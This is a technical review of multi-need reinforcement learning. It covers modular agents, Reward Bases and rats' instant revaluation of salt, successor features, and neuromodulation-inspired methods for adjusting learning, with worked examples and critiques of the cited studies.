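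The first test varied how long the agents explored. Both began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell to 1 percent over a period that ranged from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer exploration, while the modular agent did equally well at every length. With almost no random exploration, the modular agent matched or beat the single network's best results.

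Halfway through training, the second test fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had seen. The test was repeated with 50 agents of each kind. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. Before the change, the modular agent had also reached its targets sooner and overshot them less.

The two agents also had different reward formulas, so these results don't show that the separate networks were responsible. The single agent's reward comes from the drive-reduction formula, which gives the most weight to the largest shortfall. Each module's drive is the square of its own deviation. With shortfalls of 4 and 1, closing the smaller one earns the single agent 0.03 but the relevant module 1. The modular agent therefore has much more incentive to deal with small shortfalls.

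The difference matters even more in the second test. A level fixed at 20 is 15 above its target, which adds a constant 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root in the drive formula. If the program kept that level in the formula, as the published equation implies, reducing another shortfall from 4 to 3 would give the single agent a reward of only about 0.4, while the relevant module would still get 7. The single network may have lost control partly because its reward had almost disappeared. A fairer comparison would train one network on the sum of the four modules' rewards. Giving one network four outputs would also test whether separate values are enough without separate networks.

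The experiment also provides little evidence about long-term planning. The modules used Q-learning, so they had the false-control problem, but a discount factor of 0.5 kept its effects small.

The longer journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covered a wider range of environments and varied the number of needs. Modular agents still maintained their levels well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes this, and the agents' robustness to change, to their built-in exploration and to separate modules representing the task more efficiently.

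### Why conflict acts as exploration

A single-reward agent usually needs added randomness to make it explore. In a modular agent, when one module exploits what it knows, its actions can serve as exploration for the others. For example, when the delivery robot's battery runs low, the battery module sends it to the charger, perhaps along a corridor that the parcel module would never have chosen. The parcel module still learns from the trip and might find a faster route to some of the desks.

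This works especially well in Dulberg and colleagues' grid world because the agent's needs keep changing. Once the agent has topped up one level, another becomes more urgent and the agent goes elsewhere to meet it. Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that conflict between the modules is why the modular agent needed so little random exploration, but they did not test this by, for example, making the modules agree.

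Conflict between modules does not always produce enough exploration. Without added exploration, van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent performed very poorly despite its many modules, because it kept repeating the same bad route. The researchers had to add random values at the start of each game, and a bonus for rarely tried actions sped up learning further. Modules also give the agent no reason to visit a place that none of them currently values, even if it contains something useful.

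### When goals share a network

Separate networks avoid another kind of conflict, which occurs when several goals train the same network. A network learns by adjusting its weights along the gradient, the direction that most improves its objective. Gradients conflict when they point in partly opposite directions, so that a step towards one goal moves the network away from another.

In a network with two weights, the first goal's gradient might be (4, 0) and the second's (−1, 1). A small step along their sum, (3, 1), helps the first goal but harms the second, because (3, 1) and (−1, 1) have a negative dot product, −3 + 1 = −2. In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a method called gradient surgery, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The gradients become (2, 2) and (0, 1), and a small step along their sum, (2, 3), improves both goals.

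Researchers have developed many such methods for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, but careful comparisons have cast doubt on their value. Vitaly Kurin and colleagues reported in 2022 that adding the tasks' losses together matched or beat more complex methods in supervised and reinforcement learning, provided the network also used standard techniques to stabilise training and prevent overfitting. They suggested that the complex methods may help partly because they also prevent overfitting. In the same year, Derrick Xin and colleagues found that such methods did no better on language and vision tasks than a weighted sum of the losses with well-chosen weights.

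These studies did not test agents with a separate network for each reward, so they don't directly contradict Dulberg and colleagues. But they show that a poorly tuned sum can easily make a more elaborate method look better than it is. Dulberg and colleagues tuned their single network's discount factor and varied its exploration period, but they did not try other ways of combining the four needs into its reward.

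## How can an agent's priorities change at once when its needs change?

An agent that stores a separate value for each reward can change how much each reward counts without changing the stored values. An experiment on rats suggests that animals can do something similar.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber with retractable levers. One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and each time a tube then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as sea water, and rats normally find it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever.

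After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe shortage of sodium, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They showed no new interest in the other two levers, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. When salt water followed the lever again later that day, the rats liked the taste, but the lever became no more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly avoided the lever again, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

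Ordinary prediction-error learning can't produce this. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the shortage makes the salt worth +0.5. When the lever first reappears, its value is still −1, so the rat should stay away. Presenting the lever without salt gives a reward of 0, which can only raise the value towards 0. Even if salt followed every time, the value would become positive only after the eleventh taste.

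A programmer could include the body's sodium level in the state, so that the agent learns different values for different levels. But an agent that has never been short of sodium has had no chance to learn the values for low levels. Millidge and colleagues add that this method would require much more training, because the agent would have to learn from scratch how every level of every need affects every value.

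Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that the rats might occasionally have been slightly short of salt before the experiment, eaten slightly salty feed, and generalised from that experience. Byrnes thinks this explanation is less likely than an innate response, but worth checking.

### Weighting values by current needs

Reward Bases, the model that Millidge and colleagues proposed, treats the total reward as a sum of separate rewards, each multiplied by the agent's current need for it:

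r = sum over i of mᵢrᵢ

Each channel has its own value Vᵢ, which the agent learns from that channel's prediction error. When the agent has to choose, it combines the values using its needs at that moment:

V(state) = sum over i of mᵢVᵢ(state)

The model is flexible because of when it performs this last step. In an earlier multi-objective model, the agent multiplied each reward by the need before learning from it. The two models behave identically while needs stay constant, but the earlier one builds old needs into its stored values and has to relearn those values when the needs change.

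In the simulation of the salt experiment, the salt channel gives a reward of 1 for salt whether or not the animal likes it, so the salt lever acquires a salt value of 1. During training, m for salt is −1, so the lever's total value is −1. After the injection, m becomes 0.5, and the total immediately becomes 0.5. Millidge and colleagues chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation shows that the model can reproduce the reversal, but it did not predict the strength of the attraction.

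The delivery robot can switch in the same way. Suppose its need for parcels is always 1, and its need for charge is 0.2 when the battery is at 70 percent and 1.2 when it is at 20 percent. Suppose also that it has learned these values for two options.

| Option | Parcel value | Battery value | Total at 70 percent | Total at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the desks | 8 | −2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
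| Go to the charger | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

The robot heads for the desks in the first case and for the charger in the second, and its four stored values are the same in both.

This still requires a rule for setting the needs. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) define the need for a resource as the desired level minus the current level in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*. The need is negative when the body has too much of the resource, which would explain why salt disgusts a rat that already has plenty. The robot's numbers follow the same rule, with a target of 80 percent and a multiplier of 2.

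van Swieten and Bogacz derive the product mr as an approximation. If an animal's wellbeing falls with the square of its distance from the target, as −½(target − level)², an amount r of the resource improves it by exactly mr − ½r². The second term is negligible for small amounts. But an animal that is short by 1 unit and consumes 2 ends up as far above the target as it was below, so it gains nothing, while the approximation gives a gain of 2. The drive-reduction formula accounts for such overshooting, and a weighted sum of values does not.

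Needs may also affect learning. In an experiment that van Swieten and Bogacz model, animals learned that a cue preceded salt while their sodium was normal. When the animals were later short of sodium, their dopamine neurons responded to the salt but not to the cue, as if they had learned nothing. The model reproduces this by multiplying the prediction error by the animal's need, m, and then multiplying the update by m again. An animal with a need of 2 therefore learns 100 times as fast as one with a need of 0.2.

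Millidge and colleagues also use this kind of learning in their salt simulation. The simulated rat disliked the salt, so its need was −1, whose square is 1, and it learned at full speed. If it had been indifferent, with a need of 0, it would have learned nothing about where to find salt and could not have switched to seeking it later. There is no obvious reason to build this feature into a robot, since a charger's location is worth learning even when the battery is full.

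### A smaller map of the future

A successor representation also lets an agent revalue everything at once. It is a table M in which the entry for states x and y is the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit y after starting from x. Multiplying this table by the reward in each state gives the values:

V(x) = sum over y of M(x, y)r(y)

If the rewards change, the agent repeats the multiplication with the new rewards and the old table.

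Millidge and colleagues compared Reward Bases with the successor representation in a simulated room of 6 × 6 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. After each change of valuable object, both methods recovered faster than an ordinary learner, and they performed about equally well over a wide range of settings. Reward Bases stored 108 numbers (36 squares × 3 objects), while the successor representation stored 1,296 (36 squares × 36 squares). The difference grows with the size of the room, and with 10,000 squares the counts would be 30,000 and 100 million.

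The larger table can handle any new reward, such as a bonus for reaching a square that never mattered before, while Reward Bases can handle only new weightings of the rewards it already has. This limitation seems reasonable for animals, whose bodily needs are few and mostly the same throughout life. A robot's designers may find it harder to list every goal in advance.

### Dopamine neurons for food and for drink

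If the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors in predicting food and others more to errors in predicting drink. Millidge and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from an earlier experiment, in which a monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of banana or juice. The earlier analysis covered only 19 neurons from this monkey, but the team knew of no other published study with suitable recordings.

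All 19 neurons responded more to pictures that predicted more valuable rewards. In 7 of them, the strength of this effect differed significantly between banana and juice. About one neuron in 19 would pass that test by chance, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as many as 7. One neuron fired below its usual rate when the monkey saw the picture for the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. A single shared prediction error should have made that neuron fire more. The preferences remained fairly stable within a session, with a correlation of 0.69 between the first and second halves.

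Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two errors. A simulated network with 10 such mixed dopamine neurons still learned the correct values for both rewards, so a brain would not need fully separate channels. Millidge and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say its conclusions need further verification. They also cite a study in which food and water delivered directly into the stomach activated separate groups of dopamine neurons. The separation is clearer in fruit flies, which have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water and courtship.

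Evidence on how quickly dopamine responses follow a change in need is mixed. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, trained rats to expect a food pellet after a tone, then let them eat their fill. The tone then triggered less dopamine release, even before another pellet had followed it, as Reward Bases predicts. The drop occurred whether the rats had filled up on the pellets or on their ordinary feed, which suggests one channel for food in general.

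Two other results fit less well. The pellets themselves triggered as much dopamine release as before, although a lower need should have reduced that response too. After a few more pairings of tone and pellet, the response to the tone returned to its old level, even though the rats were still full. Multiplying by the current need explains the initial drop but not this recovery.

### When the old policy is the wrong one

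Reweighting gives exact values only for the policy the agent followed while learning them. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge notes that the method assumes a fixed policy. A policy that suited the agent's old needs may be a poor one for its new needs.

Suppose the robot comes to a fork. The right-hand corridor leads to a slow charger that adds 2 units of charge. The left-hand one leads to a hall, where the robot can either continue to the desks, which uses 1 unit, or turn off to a fast charger that adds 6. During training the robot always continued to the desks, so its battery value at the fork, ignoring discounting, is −1 for left and 2 for right. When charge is all that matters, reweighting sends the robot right. The stored −1 is correct for the old policy, but the robot would gain 6 units if it went left and then turned off to the fast charger.

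Each channel could instead learn the value of its own best policy, as Q-learning modules do, but summing those values leads to the false-control problem of the previous section. Another solution is to store values for several complete policies. Successor features are, for each policy and each action, the discounted totals of a list of quantities that the agent expects to collect. If the quantities are the reward channels, a weighted sum of the totals gives the value of that policy under any needs. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies:

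action = the one that maximises, over all stored policies π, the sum of mᵢQᵢ under π

Researchers call this rule generalised policy improvement. If the robot has also stored a charging policy, the battery value of going left under that policy is 6, so the robot goes left. André Barreto and colleagues proved in 2017 that, with accurate values, this rule does at least as well as every stored policy under the new weights. They also bounded how far it can fall short of the best policy. The bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has learned a policy. Each extra policy requires another full set of values, so a designer must choose which policies to store.

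A single network can take the weights as an input alongside the state, which avoids storing separate policies. Because the program records the rewards separately, it can reuse one experience to train the network for many different weights. Axel Abels and colleagues tested such a network in 2019 on problems in which the weights kept changing during training. With a memory designed to keep varied experiences, it outperformed the earlier algorithms they had adapted for comparison. The network may still behave poorly when the weights are far from those used in training. Designers can reduce this risk by including extreme needs in training, but the rats had no such preparation.

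### Planning as an alternative

A planning, or model-based, agent learns which events follow which. To choose an action, it predicts the outcome of each one and judges that outcome by its current needs. A rat that planned would see the lever, expect a salty taste, and approach because salt is now desirable.

The rat can't have relied on its memory of how good the outcome was, because salt water had always been disgusting. Robinson and Berridge argue that it must have remembered the taste itself and valued that taste afresh. Planning and Reward Bases therefore both need some innate link between low sodium and the appeal of salt. But planning uses a prediction that salt follows the lever, while Reward Bases stores only the total amount of salt to expect. An experiment could distinguish the two by changing what follows the lever while keeping the rat's needs the same. If the rat discovered the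 change while away from the lever, it could adjust immediately by planning, but with Reward Bases it would have to relearn the stored value.

Millidge and colleagues prefer stored values because animals without a cortex, such as fruit flies, also adjust their behaviour to bodily needs, but they do not deny that mammals plan as well. An older alternative, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, also keeps the learned value, and the brain's state transforms it when the cue reappears. As Robinson and Berridge present that model, it adds the logarithm of a gain κ (kappa) to the learned value. A gain of about 4.5 would turn a learned value of −1 into 0.5. The gain has to be specific to salt, because otherwise the sugar lever would have become more attractive too.

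Rats do not always change their priorities at once, which makes any simple explanation harder. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes contrasts with the salt study, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead, sugar water would have helped them more, but they favoured the lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. A planner that accounted for the value of water to a thirsty animal should have switched at once, and so should an agent with a separate value for water.

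Byrnes's explanation depends on how soon the reward arrives. In this account, the brain has one strong predictor of overall value, which can predict far ahead but must learn from experience, and many small predictors of specific events such as tasting salt. The small predictors feed into innate circuits that track the body's needs, but they respond only to events that are about to happen. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived the moment the lever retracted, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Dickinson and Balleine's work supports this explanation. Rats trained while hungry still pressed the lever often when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

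Reward Bases could accommodate this if bodily channels had low discount factors, and Millidge and colleagues allow each channel to have its own discount factor. With a factor of 0.5 per second, a drink five seconds away keeps only 3 percent of its value. The type of need may matter too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that tasting salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons under normal conditions and strongly increased it after sodium loss. As far as its authors know, this switch from punishment to reward is unique to salt. Salt, the most dramatic example of instant revaluation, may therefore be a special case.

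A robot that plans can find a new policy when its needs change, so the fork would pose no problem. It can also handle a goal that had no channel, provided it can predict the relevant outcomes. However, planning takes more computing time and requires an accurate model. With three actions per step, looking ten steps ahead means considering up to 59,049 sequences, whereas reweighting three stored values for each of three actions takes nine multiplications. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues suggest a compromise in which homeostatic agents could have a model of their own body but not of the outside world. A robot's designers usually know how fast its battery drains, even if they don't know the building it will work in.

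### Needs as slow control loops

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge describes bodily needs such as hunger as slow control loops around a faster learner. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors signals from the blood and stomach. When energy runs low, it makes food more important, the animal eats, and the importance of food falls again. The loop can be simple because the learner handles the difficult task of finding food. Millidge argues that the learning algorithm must also be simple, since insects have such loops. Millidge also argues that engineers could replace the hypothalamus with a program that adjusts an agent's goals while the agent runs.

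A commenter on the essay objects that policies can't simply be averaged, since a driver equally inclined to turn left and right at a junction should not steer straight ahead. Reward Bases avoids this problem by averaging values and then choosing a single action. Another commenter notes that a feedback loop needs no stored target. When fat cells shrink, they release less of the hormone leptin. This drop directly makes hunger neurons more active, and the amount of fat settles where these effects balance.

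The level an agent actually keeps may differ from its nominal target. With the values in the earlier table, the robot prefers the charger only when its need for charge exceeds about 0.71, which happens when the battery falls below 44 percent. Above that level it prefers deliveries, even though the designers set the target at 80 percent. To keep the battery fuller, they would have to raise the multiplier or make the robot finish charging once it has started.

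Recent homeostatic agents control much more complicated bodies. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to walk and find food by controlling the force at eight joints. It was rewarded only for bringing two nutrients closer to their targets, with small penalties for bad posture and effort. The network received both nutrient levels as inputs, and the trained animal chose red or blue food depending on which nutrient it lacked. When no available food had the right balance of nutrients, its total intake over long periods also matched patterns biologists have measured in real animals, including locusts.

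The agent could respond immediately to a shortage because it had experienced many shortages in training. But to change the relative importance of the two nutrients, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a new agent for each ratio. Varying the ratio from 1:1 to 16:1 shifted the long-term diet as expected. The agents also kept some habits that no longer worked. In tests where red and blue food had the same contents, agents that lacked the blue nutrient still tended to collect blue food, even when it mostly supplied the red nutrient, which they already had in excess.

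According to Yoshida and colleagues' review, other work has extended the approach to camera images and physical robots, and has explored whether agents become helpful when they track one another's needs. These demonstrations show that a learner can meet several changing needs with one body, but they do not reproduce the salt experiment, in which the need was new.

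## What do signals that adjust learning add?

Reweighting stored values helps the delivery robot when its priorities change, but not when someone moves the office desks and the values become wrong. After such a move, the robot needs a temporary change in how it learns or acts, such as larger corrections, more exploration or a quick switch to behaviour that suits the new layout.

### Tuning the settings while the agent runs

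The method that Schweighofer and Doya published in 2003 finds good settings by trial and error. The agent keeps a base value b for each setting: the learning rate α, the strictness of choice β and the discount factor γ. Every so often it adds a small random number ε to the base value and uses the result for a while. It also keeps a short-term and a long-term average of its reward, and updates the base value with

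b ← b + μ × (short-term average − long-term average) × ε

where μ is a step size. Suppose the base value for β is 1, the noise is +0.2 and μ is 0.5. If recent reward averages 3.5 against a long-term 3.0, the base value rises to 1.05. If recent reward averages 2.5, it falls to 0.95. In simulations of a small decision task and a pendulum, the method found suitable settings and readjusted them when conditions changed. But reward goes up and down for many reasons, so the agent needs a lot of experience to find out whether a setting was responsible.

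Meta-gradient methods calculate the effect of a setting instead of guessing at it. The learning rate is the simplest case. Let g be the direction in which one batch of experience says the agent's parameters should move, and g′ the direction that the next batch suggests after the agent has taken its step. Then

α ← α + η(g · g′)

where η is another step size. If g = (2, 1) and g′ = (1, 1), the product is 3, so a longer step would have been better and α rises. If g′ = (−1, −1), the step overshot and α falls.

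Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver used the same idea in 2018 to tune γ, along with a setting for how far the agent trusts its own value estimates. Across 57 Atari games, their agent outperformed the same agent with fixed settings. Changing γ can change the goal, so they judged every adjustment by a fixed reference discount factor and used the adjustable γ only to aid learning.

Lee and colleagues object that such methods often add extra settings, make strong assumptions about training, or depend on noisy gradients. Another difficulty is deciding what the learning rate should optimise. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) chooses the rate that maximises total reward over the learning period, rather than performance at each moment.

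### Setting them from uncertainty

Tuning by results is slow after a sudden change, since the robot may have relearned the desks before it discovers that a higher learning rate would have helped. Lee and colleagues instead compute α and β directly from two kinds of uncertainty. They train several learners side by side. The variance among the learners' estimates, E, measures the agent's ignorance, which more experience can reduce. The variance of the rewards themselves, A, measures noise that no amount of experience will remove. The agent estimates A from its squared prediction errors and then sets

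α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average of E over the available actions)

With E = 0.1 and A = 0.9, the agent learns slowly (α = 0.1) and follows its estimates closely (β = 10). If a change of layout raises E to 3 and A to 1, α rises to 0.75 and β falls to 0.33.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random payout. The five arms had average payouts between −5 and 5, and after every 500 choices there was a 40 percent chance that all the payouts would change. They compared their agent with a softmax agent with fixed settings and an algorithm that favours uncertain arms. Over 210 runs, α and the randomness of choice spiked at each change and then decayed. Their agent lost more reward than the other two just after a change, because it explored more, but it did better by the end of each period and lost less in total.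 They had tuned the settings of the other two, but not those of their own agent.

Versions that received the true uncertainties did even better, so the quality of the estimates matters. If all the learners agree on an outdated value, E and α are both close to 0 just when the agent most needs to learn. The formula for β also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave α unchanged, but E would grow a hundredfold and the values only tenfold, so the agent would choose much more randomly.

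The two signals can also work against each other. In a simulation with two arms, Lee and colleagues added extra randomness around each change, and the agent did not always relearn faster. This was partly because exploring reduced its uncertainty, which lowered its learning rate. When they held the learning rate constant, the extra exploration did speed up learning.

A bandit has no states and no delayed rewards, so the experiment leaves out much of what makes reinforcement learning hard. Lee and colleagues only propose a version for deep networks and a maze to test it in.

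### Choosing which connections may change

A learning rate usually applies to a whole network. A three-factor rule is more selective. The first two factors are the activities of the two neurons that a connection joins, xᵢ and xⱼ. Their product leaves a trace e on the connection, which fades by a factor λ at each step. The third factor is a broadcast signal M, which turns the trace into a lasting change:

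e ← λe + xᵢxⱼ

w ← w + ηMe

Suppose the robot turns left at a junction and finds a desk there three steps later. With λ = 0.8, about half of the trace from the turn remains, so a burst of M still strengthens the connections that produced the turn. If M is zero, the network stores nothing, however active it is.

In the simplest designs, M is the prediction error. Backpropamine, which Thomas Miconi and colleagues published in 2019, lets the network produce M itself. Each connection has a fixed weight w and a changeable part H, and a coefficient a controls how much the changeable part counts:

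effective weight = w + aH

H ← H + Mxᵢxⱼ, kept within fixed limits

Gradient descent over many episodes trains w, a and the part of the network that produces M. Within an episode, only H changes. The network thus learns when to change its connections. Miconi and colleagues found that when an agent had to discover which cue predicted reward, modulated networks did better than networks whose connections changed without modulation. A language model with modulation also did slightly better than one of the same size without it.

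Mei and colleagues combine a three-factor rule with a separate signal for surprise in a Go/No-Go case study. The agent receives a picture and a sound together and must respond only if one of them is the current "go" cue, which changes without warning. The agent has three networks of spiking neurons. One chooses the action, one estimates the reward, and one predicts the stimuli. The reward prediction error acts as dopamine and controls changes to the connections. When the stimuli stop matching the predictions, a noradrenaline-like signal makes the other two networks change more readily and explore more.

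The case study describes how to build and evaluate such an agent, for example by switching off the noradrenaline signal and measuring how random the agent's actions are. But the study's performance curves are labeled "hypothesized". They show what Mei and colleagues expect to happen, so they provide no evidence that the second signal helps.

### A second network that rescales the first

The robot could also adapt without changing any connections. In Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, a main network sees the current state, while a second network sees the history of states, actions and rewards and produces a signal z. If x is the total input to a neuron in the main network, the neuron's output is

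output = σ((z · wₛ)x + z · w_b)

where σ is the usual activation function, and wₛ and w_b are vectors that the neuron acquires in training. The signal therefore sets each neuron's slope and offset. A slope of 0 makes the neuron ignore its input, and a negative slope reverses its response.

Vecoven and colleagues trained the system across many versions of each of three simple tasks. In one of them, a target was worth 100, another cost 50, and the agent had to find out which was which. They then froze and released the signal during a single episode:

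1. With z frozen at its starting value, the agent explored.
2. With z free, it learned to head for the good target.
3. With z frozen again, it kept doing so, though it avoided the bad target slightly less well.
4. When the targets swapped values, it went to the wrong one.
5. With z free once more, it corrected itself.

The trained weights stayed fixed throughout, so changes in z explain the changes in behaviour.

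The modulating layer in Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021), *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* is simpler. A few extra units receive the same input x as the layer they control, and their signal multiplies that layer's activity:

m = tanh(W_m × ReLU(W_g x))

h = ReLU((Wₛx) × m), multiplied neuron by neuron

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh squeezes the signal into the range from −1 to 1. If a neuron's weighted input is 2, a signal of 0.5 reduces its output to 1, and a signal of −0.5 reduces it to 0.

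Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues added this layer to two existing methods for fast adaptation and ran each comparison with three random seeds. The layer made little difference when a point had to reach different goals or a simulated cheetah had to run at different speeds. It helped on harder problems, including a robot arm that had to push objects and open doors. An ordinary network enlarged to the same number of parameters still did worse in the two environments where they tried it. They argue that an ordinary network can already produce the similar internal activity that similar tasks need, but that a few steps of training can't change its activity enough for dissimilar tasks.

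### Can three numbers switch an agent's behaviour?

Fumarola and Ruan make a stronger claim in *Mood Manifolds*, that an operator can switch a trained agent between bold and cautious behaviour by overwriting three numbers. In the version that keeps the numbers outside the network, they enter these updates:

r′ = r − k_risk × danger

δ = r′ + γV(next state) − V(state)

V's parameters move by α × k_DA × δ × (gradient of V)

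the policy's parameters move by α × [k_DA × δ × (gradient of log P(action)) + k_ent × (gradient of entropy)]

The "dopamine" gain k_DA multiplies the prediction error. The two "serotonin" gains reward varied actions (k_ent) and penalise danger (k_risk). For each of the 36 settings, Fumarola and Ruan trained five agents from scratch for 50,000 episodes each, using different random seeds.

In a set of rooms with lava, spikes and an amulet to collect, they report these results:

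| Setting | k_DA | k_ent | k_risk | Return | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 4.1% |
| High dopamine | 4 | 0 | 0 | 116 | 12.3% |
| High serotonin | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 85 | 1.3% |
| Mixed | 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 105 | 4.9% |

Some of these returns don't fit the task description. The single amulet adds 100 to the return and death in lava subtracts 100, so an agent that dies in 12.3 percent of episodes could average at most about 75. Either the task has rewards missing from the description, or the returns are wrong.

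The effect of the dopamine gain is also puzzling. With k_ent at 0, the gain multiplies every gradient by the same number. Adam, the optimiser Fumarola and Ruan use, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which should largely cancel a constant gain. A cap on the size of gradients could leave some effect, but it isn't obvious why that would triple the death rate.

A more basic problem with the claim about switching is that the three numbers are used only in training updates, so overwriting them after training can't affect a network whose weights stay fixed.

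An appendix shows an agent, trained with the high-dopamine setting, changing its behaviour mid-episode. Soon after the setting changes at step 100, the agent acts more randomly and keeps further from a ghost, supposedly without any weight updates. The algorithm as published can't produce this, and the traces are labelled "illustrative" in the caption.

For the claim to hold, the numbers have to reach the choice of action. There are several ways to arrange this:

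- The policy network could receive them as inputs and train with many different values, as in the other version of *Mood Manifolds*.
- The agent could learn separate values for reward and danger and subtract k_risk times the danger value when it chooses. As with any reweighting, those values would be accurate only for the policy that produced them.
- The operator could control randomness through the β of the softmax rule, which needs no retraining.

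A fair test would freeze the weights, change the numbers during only some episodes, and include values that the agent did not encounter in training. Vecoven and colleagues' experiment with z comes close, but there the second network, rather than an operator, sets the signal.

### Where the two families blur

In Fumarola and Ruan's maze game, the added safety seems to come from the danger gain, which is a weight on a reward channel and so changes the agent's goal. The baseline agent hit a ghost in 2.1 percent of episodes, compared with 0.7 percent with the danger penalty alone and 2.5 percent with the bonus for varied actions alone.

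One way to classify a signal is by whether it would change the best policy if training could continue forever. A constant gain on the prediction error changes how fast an agent learns but not which policy collects the most reward. A danger penalty or a different discount factor can change the best policy. The bonus for varied actions is harder to classify because it is usually meant to encourage exploration, but while it is active the agent will give up some reward to stay unpredictable. Curiosity bonuses similarly encourage exploration but can lead the agent to give up reward.

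A signal can also change type when it is combined with others. In the policy update above, a gain of 4 with an entropy bonus of 0.05 gives the same direction as a gain of 1 with a bonus of 0.0125. Raising the "dopamine" number therefore also reduces the relative weight on varied actions, so the operator can't treat the three numbers as independent controls.

### Recent tests on continual learning

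The best-controlled recent experiments come from continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. They test modulation on image classification rather than reinforcement learning, so they don't show how it affects an agent's choices.

Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, address a temporary problem. When new classes of image appear, a network's accuracy on the old ones drops sharply and then recovers, even if it keeps training on all the old data. Their network multiplies its weights by a gain g, inspired by noradrenaline, which rises when the network's answers are uncertain:

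effective weight = g × w

g ← λg + (1 − λ)g₀ + ηH

H measures the uncertainty of the answers, g₀ is the normal gain, and λ controls how quickly the gain returns to g₀. The gain multiplies the gradient for w and then multiplies w itself, so it scales each step by g². A gain of 1.5 makes the steps 2.25 times as large.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that the network received two classes at a time, the results over five runs were:

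| Training method | Average temporary drop | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing gain | 13.4% | 90.6% |
| Plain gradient descent | 24.1% | 89.5% |
| Adam | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 42.5% | 89.4% |

The methods reached about the same final accuracy, so the benefit is a smoother transition, which matters for a system that people use while it is still learning. On rotated handwritten digits, plain gradient descent did as well as the changing gain.

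Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also applied the same uncertainty signal to the learning rate alone, with steps of matching size. On handwritten digits, this version learned new classes well but had the largest temporary drops in performance of all the variants compared. At least in this setting, a signal that only speeds up learning is not enough to limit these drops, and rescaling the network's activity helps.

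Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, use a controller network that sends four signals to every neuron. Two of them mix the neuron's current weights θ with φ, a slow-moving average of its past weights:

w = a₁θ + a₂φ

The other two set the neuron's response to negative inputs and add an offset to its output. In the hardest test, the network had to memorise random labels for photographs, with new labels in each task. NeuMoSync averaged 64.7 percent accuracy, and the best established method in the main comparison reached 38.2 percent.

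That gap exaggerates what modulation adds. A plain vision transformer, a stronger type of network than the small ones in the main comparison, averaged 60.4 percent over the whole sequence of tasks. The difference appeared late in the sequence, because the transformer gradually lost its ability to learn and the modulated network did not. Over the last tenth of the tasks, the transformer averaged 47.2 percent and NeuMoSync 69.3 percent.

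Razavi Rohani and colleagues then removed the controller and let each neuron learn its own four numbers. Performance fell sharply, which suggests that the signals have to respond to the current input and to the rest of the network. NeuMoSync's advantage came from what it carried over from earlier tasks, since it did not learn unusually fast from a fresh start.

When a new task begins, the gain in Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues' design rises, which amplifies the weights and speeds up their changes. In NeuMoSync, the signal that multiplies the current weights shrinks instead, which temporarily reduces their influence. Both designs work, so the biological idea that surprise should raise the gain is one design option, not a general rule.

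### Would a recurrent network learn this unaided?

A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back in at the next step, which gives it a memory. If it trains across many tasks and receives its latest action and reward as inputs, it can learn to adapt to a new task by changing its activity while its weights stay fixed.

Many recurrent networks already contain something close to a modulatory signal. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, each memory cell c follows the rule

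c ← f × c + i × (new input)

where the network computes the gates f and i afresh at every step. If f = 1 − α and i = α, and the new input is a reward, the cell holds a running average of reward with learning rate α. A network that opens the input gate after a surprise has raised its own learning rate. Mei and colleagues note that an LSTM's forget gate, f, could approximate neuromodulatory signals.

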